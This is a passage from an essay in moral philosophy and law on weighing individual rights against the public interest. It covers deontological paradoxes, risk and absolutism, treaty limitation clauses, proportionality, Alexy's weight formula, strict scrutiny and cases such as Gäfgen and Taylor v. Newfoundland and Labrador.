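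The obvious reply is that Mary should ask the men for their consent. A might agree to the left dial if she also turns the right one, and B might agree to the reverse. Huemer answers that each man might be so indignant at being tortured that he will consent only to the dial that helps him, even though he would rather she turned both than neither. If consent is essential, Mary must then leave both men in greater pain.

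Another reply is that Mary should judge the two turns as one plan, under which she sacrifices neither man to the other. Huemer considers a version of this and finds it ad hoc. He imagines that Mary turns only the left dial and then leaves her job. Ten years later she finds the same two men in another prison and turns only the right dial. Most deontologists would condemn both acts, and he sees no reason to judge them differently if they are one second apart.

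The two cases differ in Mary's intentions as well as in the delay. The Mary who left her job sacrificed A to B when she turned the left dial, and she did not intend to make it up to A. If she plans from the start to turn both dials, she can truthfully tell each man that she is trying to reduce his pain. This difference matters to anyone who thinks the wrong consists in using one person for the sake of another.

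The difficulty is greatest after the first turn, when B would do best if Mary stopped. She may owe it to A to continue, but Huemer points out that a thief who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to repay him. B's position is a little different because he got his relief at A's expense, so turning the right dial is more like taking back from B something that Mary took from A. The comparison is not perfect, since B had a right not to be tortured. It also implies that any guard who found the left dial already turned could turn the right one, which Huemer expects deontologists to deny. Still, accepting that implication seems better than agreeing that Mary may turn the left dial and stop there.

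### Small chances of violating a right

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked in 2006 how absolutists should act when they do not know whether an act would violate a right. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. They supposed that an absolutist would forbid shooting the skier if he were endangering the ten by accident, but not if he were doing so on purpose. Nobody can be sure whether he intends to kill them.

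Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, develops the problem with criminal trials, because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to punish an innocent person. He thinks that an absolutist has three options:

- If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict anyone, because they are never completely certain.
- If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition practically never applies. A judge who was 99 per cent sure that a prisoner was innocent could still hang him if enough good would come of it.
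- If the prohibition applies above some level of risk, such as 5 per cent, two acceptable convictions can add up to an unacceptable pair. When each defendant has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 8 per cent.

The third option becomes worse when applied to a whole justice system. Suppose courts convict 10,000 people, each with only a one in a thousand chance of being innocent. About ten innocent people will go to prison, and at least one almost certainly will. If the limit applies to the whole series of trials, no large society can punish crime.

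Applying the limit to each defendant separately avoids this, but Huemer has a counterexample. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10 per cent risk of a rights violation on any one person. A soldier can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The rule forbids the shot but allows the bombing, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

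In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes that absolutists can give guidance about risky acts if they ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. This would let the courts convict. But if the courts ignore a one in a thousand chance of convicting an innocent person in each of the 10,000 cases, they also ignore the about ten innocent people they will almost certainly imprison.

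Absolutists might do better to say that a defendant has an absolute right to a fair trial with a high standard of proof, but no absolute right to a correct verdict. A state could respect the right to a fair trial in all 10,000 trials. A man who had spent ten years in prison for somebody else's crime would still seem to be owed something, but that could be because the state had justifiably infringed a different, non-absolute right.

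Huemer recommends that people who think any right can give way multiply a right's weight by the chance of violating it. This applies expected utility theory, which ranks acts by the average value of their possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that deontologists can use the theory too, because that value does not have to be welfare and can depend partly on who does what.

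Suppose a government makes ten million people take a vaccine that kills one in a million of them. It can expect to kill ten people, although it cannot know which ten. If each of these deaths counts fifty times as much as a death prevented, the programme has to prevent more than 500 deaths. It would be permissible if it prevented 5,000 but not if it prevented 200.

That second verdict is doubtful. Preventing 200 deaths reduces each person's risk of dying by 20 in a million, while the vaccine adds only 1 in a million. If everybody runs the same risks, the programme is a good bet for every one of them, including those whom it will kill. A weight of 50 makes more sense when officials impose a danger on some people for the benefit of others. (Forcing people to take the vaccine may infringe another right, but that objection does not depend on the ten deaths.)

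Multiplying by probabilities would also allow the surgeon in the million-life transplant to kill the young man when his death would almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose killing him has only a one in 10,000 chance of producing the cure. On average this saves 100 lives, twice the threshold of 50. Nagel, in another passage that Cook quotes, wanted people to keep to absolutist restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Requiring certainty as well as a large gain would protect the young man. But a government that faced 10,000 such diseases, one after another, could expect to save a million people by killing 10,000. Anyone who would kill one person to save a hundred for certain has to explain why the government may not do this.

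## How human rights law weighs rights against the public interest

A government that signs a human rights treaty agrees in advance which rights it may restrict for the public good, and on what conditions. Because judges have to rule on whether it has kept to those conditions, they must be more precise about the strength of a right than philosophers need to be.

### Limits, emergencies and rights that no government may suspend

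The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) has a single limitation clause, article 29(2), which allows the law to limit people's rights only to secure the rights of others or to satisfy what morality, public order and "the general welfare" justly require in a democracy. Read literally, the clause would apply even to the right not to be tortured. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the states that later wrote human rights treaties instead attached separate limitation clauses to particular rights.

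Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) protect private and family life, religion, expression and assembly. A government may restrict these rights only if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose listed in the article, such as public safety, health or the rights of others. The lists differ, so the economic well-being of the country can justify restricting private life but not speech, and national security can justify restricting speech but not worship. The Convention, like Dworkin's filter, therefore excludes some reasons before any weighing begins.

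The main United Nations treaty in this field is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966). In 1984 legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to agree on how states should apply its exceptions, and the United Nations published their conclusions as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The principles, which are not binding, require a state to justify any limit it imposes on a right, to interpret its own powers strictly, and to use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. Measures justified on public health grounds must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick.

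Article 4 of the Covenant also allows a state to suspend, or "derogate from", many of its obligations when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. According to the United Nations principles, such a threat must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. The government has to proclaim the emergency, give other states its reasons, and restore all rights in full afterwards. It should then compensate people who suffered injustice. It may not derogate if the ordinary limitation clauses are enough to deal with the danger.

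The quarantine would not qualify, because a hundred deaths in a city of a million, though serious, do not threaten the life of the nation. The authority would therefore have to justify the confinement under the ordinary rules. Article 5 of the European Convention permits lawful detention to prevent the spread of infectious diseases. It does not specify whether the person detained has to be infected, and the 950 healthy travellers could reasonably argue that it does not cover them.

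The Covenant lists rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency. They include the right to life, freedom from slavery, freedom from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Even then, no state may experiment on people without their consent, imprison them for a contractual debt, or punish them under a criminal law passed after they acted.

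Some rights on this list still have limits. The Covenant forbids *arbitrary* killing, so a police officer may sometimes shoot an attacker. It protects belief more strictly than public worship, so a government may close crowded churches during an epidemic. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, stated in its *General Comments and Recommendations* that the ban on torture and ill-treatment allows neither limitation nor derogation. This ban is the closest treaty law comes to the absolute rights that Gewirth defended.

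### The steps of a proportionality test

When a right can be limited, many constitutional courts and the European Court of Human Rights ask whether the restriction is proportionate. Courts name and arrange the steps of this test differently, but the restriction must usually have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

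The quarantine easily passes the early steps. Preventing deaths is a legitimate aim. Confinement is suitable if it helps to prevent deaths, even if it does not prevent them all, and necessary if no less restrictive measure would work as well. Confining the 950 healthy travellers would fail the necessity step if a quick and reliable test for infection existed.

Necessity is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because a gentler measure usually works a little less well. Suppose the travellers could stay in their own homes, with officials checking on them every day, and this would prevent 90 of the 100 deaths. Confinement in a guarded hotel still counts as necessary, since nothing gentler prevents all 100. When the court decides, in the last step, whether the hotel's benefit justifies the burden on the travellers, it should compare the ten extra lives saved with the extra burden of being in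 a hotel instead of at home. A court that compares all 100 lives with the whole burden credits the hotel with 90 lives that the authority could have saved by gentler means.

The early steps depend mostly on facts, so a judge can use them to strike down a pointless or needlessly harsh measure without deciding how much liberty is worth. The judge has to decide that only at the last step.

### Alexy's weight formula

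Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tried to show that judges can take the last step rationally. His basic rule is that the more a measure sets back one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A second rule is that the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain the facts behind it must be. He combined the two in a formula:

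*W*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) ÷ (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

In the quarantine, *i* stands for the travellers' liberty and *j* for public health. *I*ᵢ is how seriously confinement interferes with liberty, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously releasing the travellers would damage public health. *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, their importance apart from any particular case. *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ measure how reliable the evidence for each effect is. The result, *W*ᵢⱼ, is the weight of liberty relative to public health in this case. Liberty prevails if the result is greater than 1, public health if it is less than 1, and a result of 1 is a tie.

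Alexy graded interferences as light, moderate or serious and gave these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He gave evidence a value of 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If the right and the public interest have equal abstract weights, those weights cancel out.

Suppose that early in the outbreak nobody is sure how infectious the disease is. Confinement in the hotel is a serious interference (4), and its effect on the travellers is certain (1). The danger to the public is also serious (4), but the evidence for it is only plausible (½). The result is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2, so liberty prevails and the authority must let the travellers go. If confining them at home instead is only a moderate interference (2), the result is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie.

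Other assumptions change the outcome. Alexy thought the right to life has a greater abstract weight than a general freedom to act as one likes, so one row of the table gives public health twice the abstract weight of liberty.

| Interference with liberty | Evidence of serious danger | Abstract weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Plausible | Equal | 4 ÷ 2 = 2, liberty prevails |
| Moderate | Plausible | Equal | 2 ÷ 2 = 1, a tie |
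| Serious | Reliable | Equal | 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie |
| Serious | Plausible | Liberty 2, health 4 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1, a tie |
| Moderate | Reliable | Equal | 2 ÷ 4 = ½, public health prevails |

Because ties are so common, it matters who wins them. Alexy held that balancing leaves discretion in a tie, which in practice favours the government. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that the common definition of proportionality gives the government the benefit of the doubt, because it forbids a measure only when the interference with a right outweighs what the measure achieves. The article adds that who should get the benefit of the doubt is a question of substance that cannot be settled by the structure of the test. The Siracusa rule that a state must justify its limits on rights suggests that the individual should win ties, since a state that can show only a tie has arguably not justified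 the limit.

One can also use the formula to work out what a court must have assumed. The German Federal Constitutional Court once upheld a ban on cannabis although it considered the legislature's evidence only "maintainable", which Alexy scored as ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator could be no more than 2, so the ban could survive only if it interfered with liberty moderately at most. A person facing prison for possessing cannabis might well dispute that assumption, which the formula at least makes explicit.

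The results depend partly on the choice of numbers. If a serious interference counted as 3 instead of 4, confinement at home would score 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or 1⅓, and liberty would win instead of tying. Thomas Riehm objected that Alexy's way of forming the scale is not transparent. Alexy made the values rise steeply because he thought rights grow disproportionately stronger as the interference becomes more serious. His example was life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On a finer scale of nine grades, each worth double the one below, the prisoner's liberty has a weight of 256. If one instead numbers the grades 1 to 9 and subtracts, it has a weight of only 8. This is a good argument for a steep scale, but not for doubling in particular. Alexy accepted that the numbers only illustrate judgements that people have to make in words.

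The formula also has no separate variable for the number of people affected. Ten deaths and a hundred deaths are both serious, so both would presumably score 4, although people who believe in thresholds think the difference in numbers can be decisive. A judge could put a hundred deaths in a higher grade, but would then have to decide how harms to different people add up, which raises the problem of Jones and the football viewers.

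### Strict scrutiny in the United States

American courts apply a different test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict certain fundamental rights or classify people by race. Winkler (2006) explains in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* that the government must show that it has a compelling objective and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, restricting no more and no less activity than necessary. An ordinary economic regulation need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose.

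Strict scrutiny has no separate last step in which judges compare the benefit with the burden, though they can hardly decide whether an objective is compelling without considering the burden it has to justify. The rule against restricting too little can expose a bad motive. A council that closes the sect's hall to reduce noise, but leaves a louder nightclub open, probably had some motive besides reducing noise.

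In 1972 the legal scholar Gerald Gunther described strict scrutiny as "strict" in theory and "fatal in fact", and generations of American lawyers learned that hardly any law survived it. Winkler checked this in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* by examining every strict scrutiny decision that the federal courts published between 1990 and 2003. The law survived in 30 per cent of cases, with the rate falling from 40 per cent in the early 1990s to 20 per cent in the early 2000s. The rate was nearly 60 per cent in religious liberty cases but averaged 24 per cent in most other areas. Federal laws survived half the time, state laws 29 per cent of the time and local laws 17 per cent.

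Rights therefore do not always override the public interest under this test. But the share of laws that survive is a poor measure of how strict the test is, because governments may avoid passing laws they expect courts to strike down, and people with weak cases may not sue. If legislators are very cautious, most laws might survive even a very strict test.

### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

Some judgments rule out a kind of treatment without weighing rights against the public interest. Germany passed an aviation security law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a confused man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft. The law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use to kill people, if nothing else would avert the danger. Six people brought a complaint, arguing that they often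 flew and might be on such a plane.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. The German constitution allows Parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but it makes human dignity inviolable. The judges held that the state would treat the crew and passengers as mere objects if it killed them to save others. They called the idea that people who board a plane consent to this a "preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway. The constitution, they held, protects a life however little of it remains. The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

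The judges also worried about mistakes, because a minister would usually be acting on suspicion. Pilots and cabin crew had told them that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening on board, that messages from the cabin are unreliable, and that the situation can change in seconds.

The claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is philosophically doubtful. By Thomson's test it would not, because a missile would stop an empty plane just as well. The passengers are more like the workman on the side track than the surgeon's young man. A better ground for the decision is that the state would itself be killing innocent people, which needs more justification than failing to save others. Even so, shooting down the plane might shorten each passenger's life by ten minutes and save thousands of people on the ground. The principle that every life counts equally does not obviously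 favour the passengers, because it applies equally to the people on the ground.

The judges treated hijackers differently. If only hijackers are on board, shooting the plane down serves an important aim, may achieve it, and may be the only way to do so. It will almost certainly kill them, but they created the danger and can end it at any moment by turning away. The judges thought that this reduces the weight of the interference, much as Kamm thought that an attacker's right is weaker than usual. (This part of the law fell as well, but only because the federal legislature had no power to authorise the armed forces to act in this way.)

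They did not decide whether a person who shot down a plane with passengers on board would be guilty of a crime. They also left open whether people might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, so the ruling does not settle what officials may do in the kind of catastrophe Moore had in mind.

### Threatening a kidnapper

The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) is the closest case in European law to the ticking bomb scenario. In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen suffocated an eleven-year-old boy and demanded a ransom from the family. When the police arrested him, they hoped the boy was still alive. Frankfurt's deputy police chief told an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. The officer did so, and Gäfgen then told the police where to find the body.

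The Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not cruel enough to be torture. The Convention forbids both absolutely, and the judges ruled that not even "the protection of human life" could justify compromising the right to be free from them (quoted in Strasbourg Observers 2010). The police probably had as good a motive as police ever have for such a threat, but they were wrong to think the boy could still be saved.

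A German court had convicted the officers but imposed only suspended fines, and Gäfgen had received no compensation. The European Court found this inadequate, even though Germany had admitted the wrong. The hiker who broke into the cabin owed its owner amends for infringing his right, but nobody would punish her. In the Court's view the officers, unlike the hiker, had no justification, so they had violated a right and punishment was appropriate.

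Gäfgen also complained that his trial was unfair. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains that the trial court excluded the confessions that resulted from the threat but admitted the physical evidence to which they led. He confessed again at the trial, and the Court held that the trial was fair. According to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the judges divided by eleven votes to six on both complaints. Some critics, including judges in the minority, thought that the ruling on the trial weakened the absolute ban, since police officers have more reason to threaten suspects if prosecutors can use the resulting evidence. This worry is fair, but one can consistently hold that the state must never threaten a suspect and that a murderer should not go free because it did.

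Even when a right is absolute, judges have to decide what it covers. A policeman who angrily shouts at a suspect has not treated him inhumanly, so they must decide how bad treatment has to be before the ban on inhuman treatment applies. If they take into account what the police hoped to achieve, they are weighing the right against the public interest, even though an absolute right is not supposed to be weighed.

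### Compulsory vaccination and a travel ban

The European Court of Human Rights' *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021) concerned a much smaller burden. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Nobody may vaccinate a child by force, but the authorities can fine parents who refuse without good reason, and nurseries can turn their children away. Several families argued that this violated their right to respect for private life. They lost by sixteen votes to one, according to the Court's press release, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021).

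The judges found a pressing social need to protect people against these diseases and to stop vaccination rates from falling. They held that social solidarity requires most people to accept a minimal risk for the sake of the most vulnerable, and that the policy was consistent with the best interests of children.

The passengers on the hijacked plane would lose their lives for other people, whereas a vaccinated child runs a tiny risk and normally gains protection in return. Solidarity matters most when a disease is so rare that an unvaccinated child is safe as long as everyone else is vaccinated. But solidarity cannot explain the whole Czech list, because one of the nine diseases is tetanus, which people do not catch from one another. That requirement has to rest on the child's own interests. It is also uncomfortable that the child loses the nursery place because the parents refused.

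In February 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*, a case very close to the quarantine example. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Newfoundland and Labrador had banned most non-residents from entering the province. A woman from outside the province wanted to enter after her mother died. Officials refused her an exemption, then granted one when she asked them to reconsider. *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), an article from the Canadian law firm BLG, puts the delay at ten days.

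The province argued that Canadians had no constitutional right simply to travel from one province to another, much like the official who thinks the travellers lose nothing they had a right to. All the judges rejected this argument. They disagreed about which clause of the Canadian Charter of Rights contains the right, but agreed that the ban infringed it and that the infringement was justified, as the other official would say.

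According to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the trial judge went through the steps and found that reducing the spread of the disease by travellers was important enough, given how vulnerable the province was. The judge also found that the ban was rationally connected to that aim and that no less restrictive measure would have been an effective substitute. The Supreme Court majority then compared benefit with burden and concluded that saving lives and protecting health "outweighed the temporary limits on free movement" (quoted in Mach, *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights*, 2026).

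The evidence at the time was thin. The province and several outside parties asked the Court to adopt the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. BLG reports that the majority saw no need for it, because the ordinary test already gives governments considerable leeway when evidence is inconclusive. The majority also refused to judge the ban with hindsight.

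This leeway is hard to reconcile with Alexy's rule that a heavier interference needs more certain evidence. If keeping a daughter from mourning with her family is a serious interference, and the evidence was only plausible, his formula gives 2 and she should win. The province can avoid this result if the interference was moderate, if the evidence was better than plausible, or if life has more abstract weight than freedom of movement. The last is the most convincing. If a government waits for reliable evidence about a new disease, that evidence may come from people's deaths.

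Taylor had asked for a declaration about her rights, not for damages. The case therefore leaves open whether a province owes money to people whose rights it has justifiably infringed.

### Whether balancing turns rights into interests

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought balancing gives up what makes rights distinctive. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he contrasted norms, which people either comply with or break, with values, which they can realise to different degrees. In his view, judges who treat a right as a value put it on the same level as the policies it was supposed to limit. He also complained, in a passage that Alexy quotes, that judges without rational standards weigh things "either arbitrarily or unreflectively".

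Alexy answered the complaint about standards with examples. In one, the German satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court thought that such an award seriously interfered with freedom of expression. It judged that "born Murderer" harmed the officer moderately at most, because it was one of a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth, so the magazine won on that point. The judges regarded the humiliation of being called a "cripple" as a serious harm too, and the magazine lost on that point. Other people might grade the insults differently, but they would have to give reasons, as the judges did, so the grading was neither arbitrary nor unreflective.

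A further objection is that things as different as an insult and a sum of money have no common measure. Alexy replied that judges compare only the constitutional importance of such things. The comment *On Apples and Oranges* (2013) points out that Alexander Aleinikoff, who is often cited for this objection, did not think such comparisons were impossible. He thought the problem was finding a scale that does not come from the judges' own preferences.

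Alexy's examples do not entirely solve that problem. Schauer, in *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, accepts Alexy's defence of balancing as rational but adds that a judge can reason rationally without being externally constrained. A judge told only to balance has no such constraint. But if a constitution requires a hearing within 48 hours of an arrest, a judge who thinks 72 hours would be reasonable must still release a prisoner who has not had a hearing by the deadline.

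The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis pressed the charge that balancing reduces rights to mere interests. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), he argued that it treats moral questions as questions of measurement. In the example of the sect and its neighbours, if people should not lose their liberty because others despise them, a judge is already wrong to ask how intensely the neighbours despise the sect. In *Distinguishing Permissibility from Proportionality*, Gunatilleke (2026) makes a related criticism of the December 2025 judgment in *Tsaava and Others v. Georgia*. He argues that a clearly unlawful interference with free expression is impermissible from the start, so the European Court did not need to consider whether it was proportionate.

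A defender of proportionality can accept much of this. Judges can exclude the neighbours' contempt when they ask whether the council has a legitimate aim, so that they never weigh it. Alexy also thought that hardly any reason could justify the gravest interferences, but that still allows for some exceptions. If the judges in Gäfgen's case had weighed the threat against the chance of saving a child, they might have found for the police, and they could avoid that risk only by refusing to weigh the threat at all.

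Greer (2004), in *"Balancing" and the European Court of Human Rights*, applied the dispute between Habermas and Alexy to the European Court's decisions and concluded that Alexy's model is preferable, with some modification. This seems right at least for articles 8 to 11, because judges cannot decide whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" without considering what it achieves and how much it harms the right. Habermas's position is more persuasive about torture, which the treaties prohibit without exception, so judges have nothing to weigh.

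### Which public interest the courts are weighing

To weigh a right against the public interest, a judge must know what the public interest is as well as how important the right is. *Reconciling Human Rights and the Public Interest* (McHarg, 1999) links the uncertainty in the European Court of Human Rights' decisions to conceptual problems about the public interest. Judges often refer to a "fair balance" between the individual and the community without explaining what the community's interest consists of.

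In *Hatton v. United Kingdom*, which Greer also discusses, people living near Heathrow airport complained that night flights kept them awake. The government defended the flights on the ground of the country's economic well-being. In 2001 a panel of the European Court found a violation of the residents' rights, partly because the government had not properly investigated how much the flights contributed to the economy. In 2003 a larger panel disagreed and allowed the government more discretion. Bentham would count both the airlines' profits and the passengers' convenience towards the public interest. Barry would count only what people gain as members of the public, and would treat the airlines' profits as a special interest, like the residents' sleep. A court must choose between these accounts to determine how much the flights serve the public interest.

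In May 2026 the 46 member states of the Council of Europe adopted a declaration on migration and the European Convention on Human Rights. The declaration is not legally binding (Needleman 2026, *The Chișinău Declaration*). One of its recitals, quoted in Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*, describes the search for a fair balance between the general interest and individual rights as inherent in the whole Convention. Governments can agree on that wording and still disagree about whether a deportation serves the general interest because it makes residents safer or because most residents want it.

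Alexy's reply to the objection about a common measure helps here too. Judges who ask how important something is under the treaty can leave out benefits that the treaty does not recognise. This works well for a short list of aims, like the one for limiting worship, but less well for "economic well-being", which could cover almost anything that makes somebody richer.

If Greer is right to prefer a version of Alexy's model, its structure can still reduce the uncertainty, because under it a government must specify the benefit it claims and the evidence for it. This is simple for the quarantine, where the benefit is a hundred lives. At Heathrow, the government would have had to estimate how much the economy would lose if the flights left a few hours later. Judges can insist on such figures without any theory of the public interest, but they still have to decide whose gains to count.
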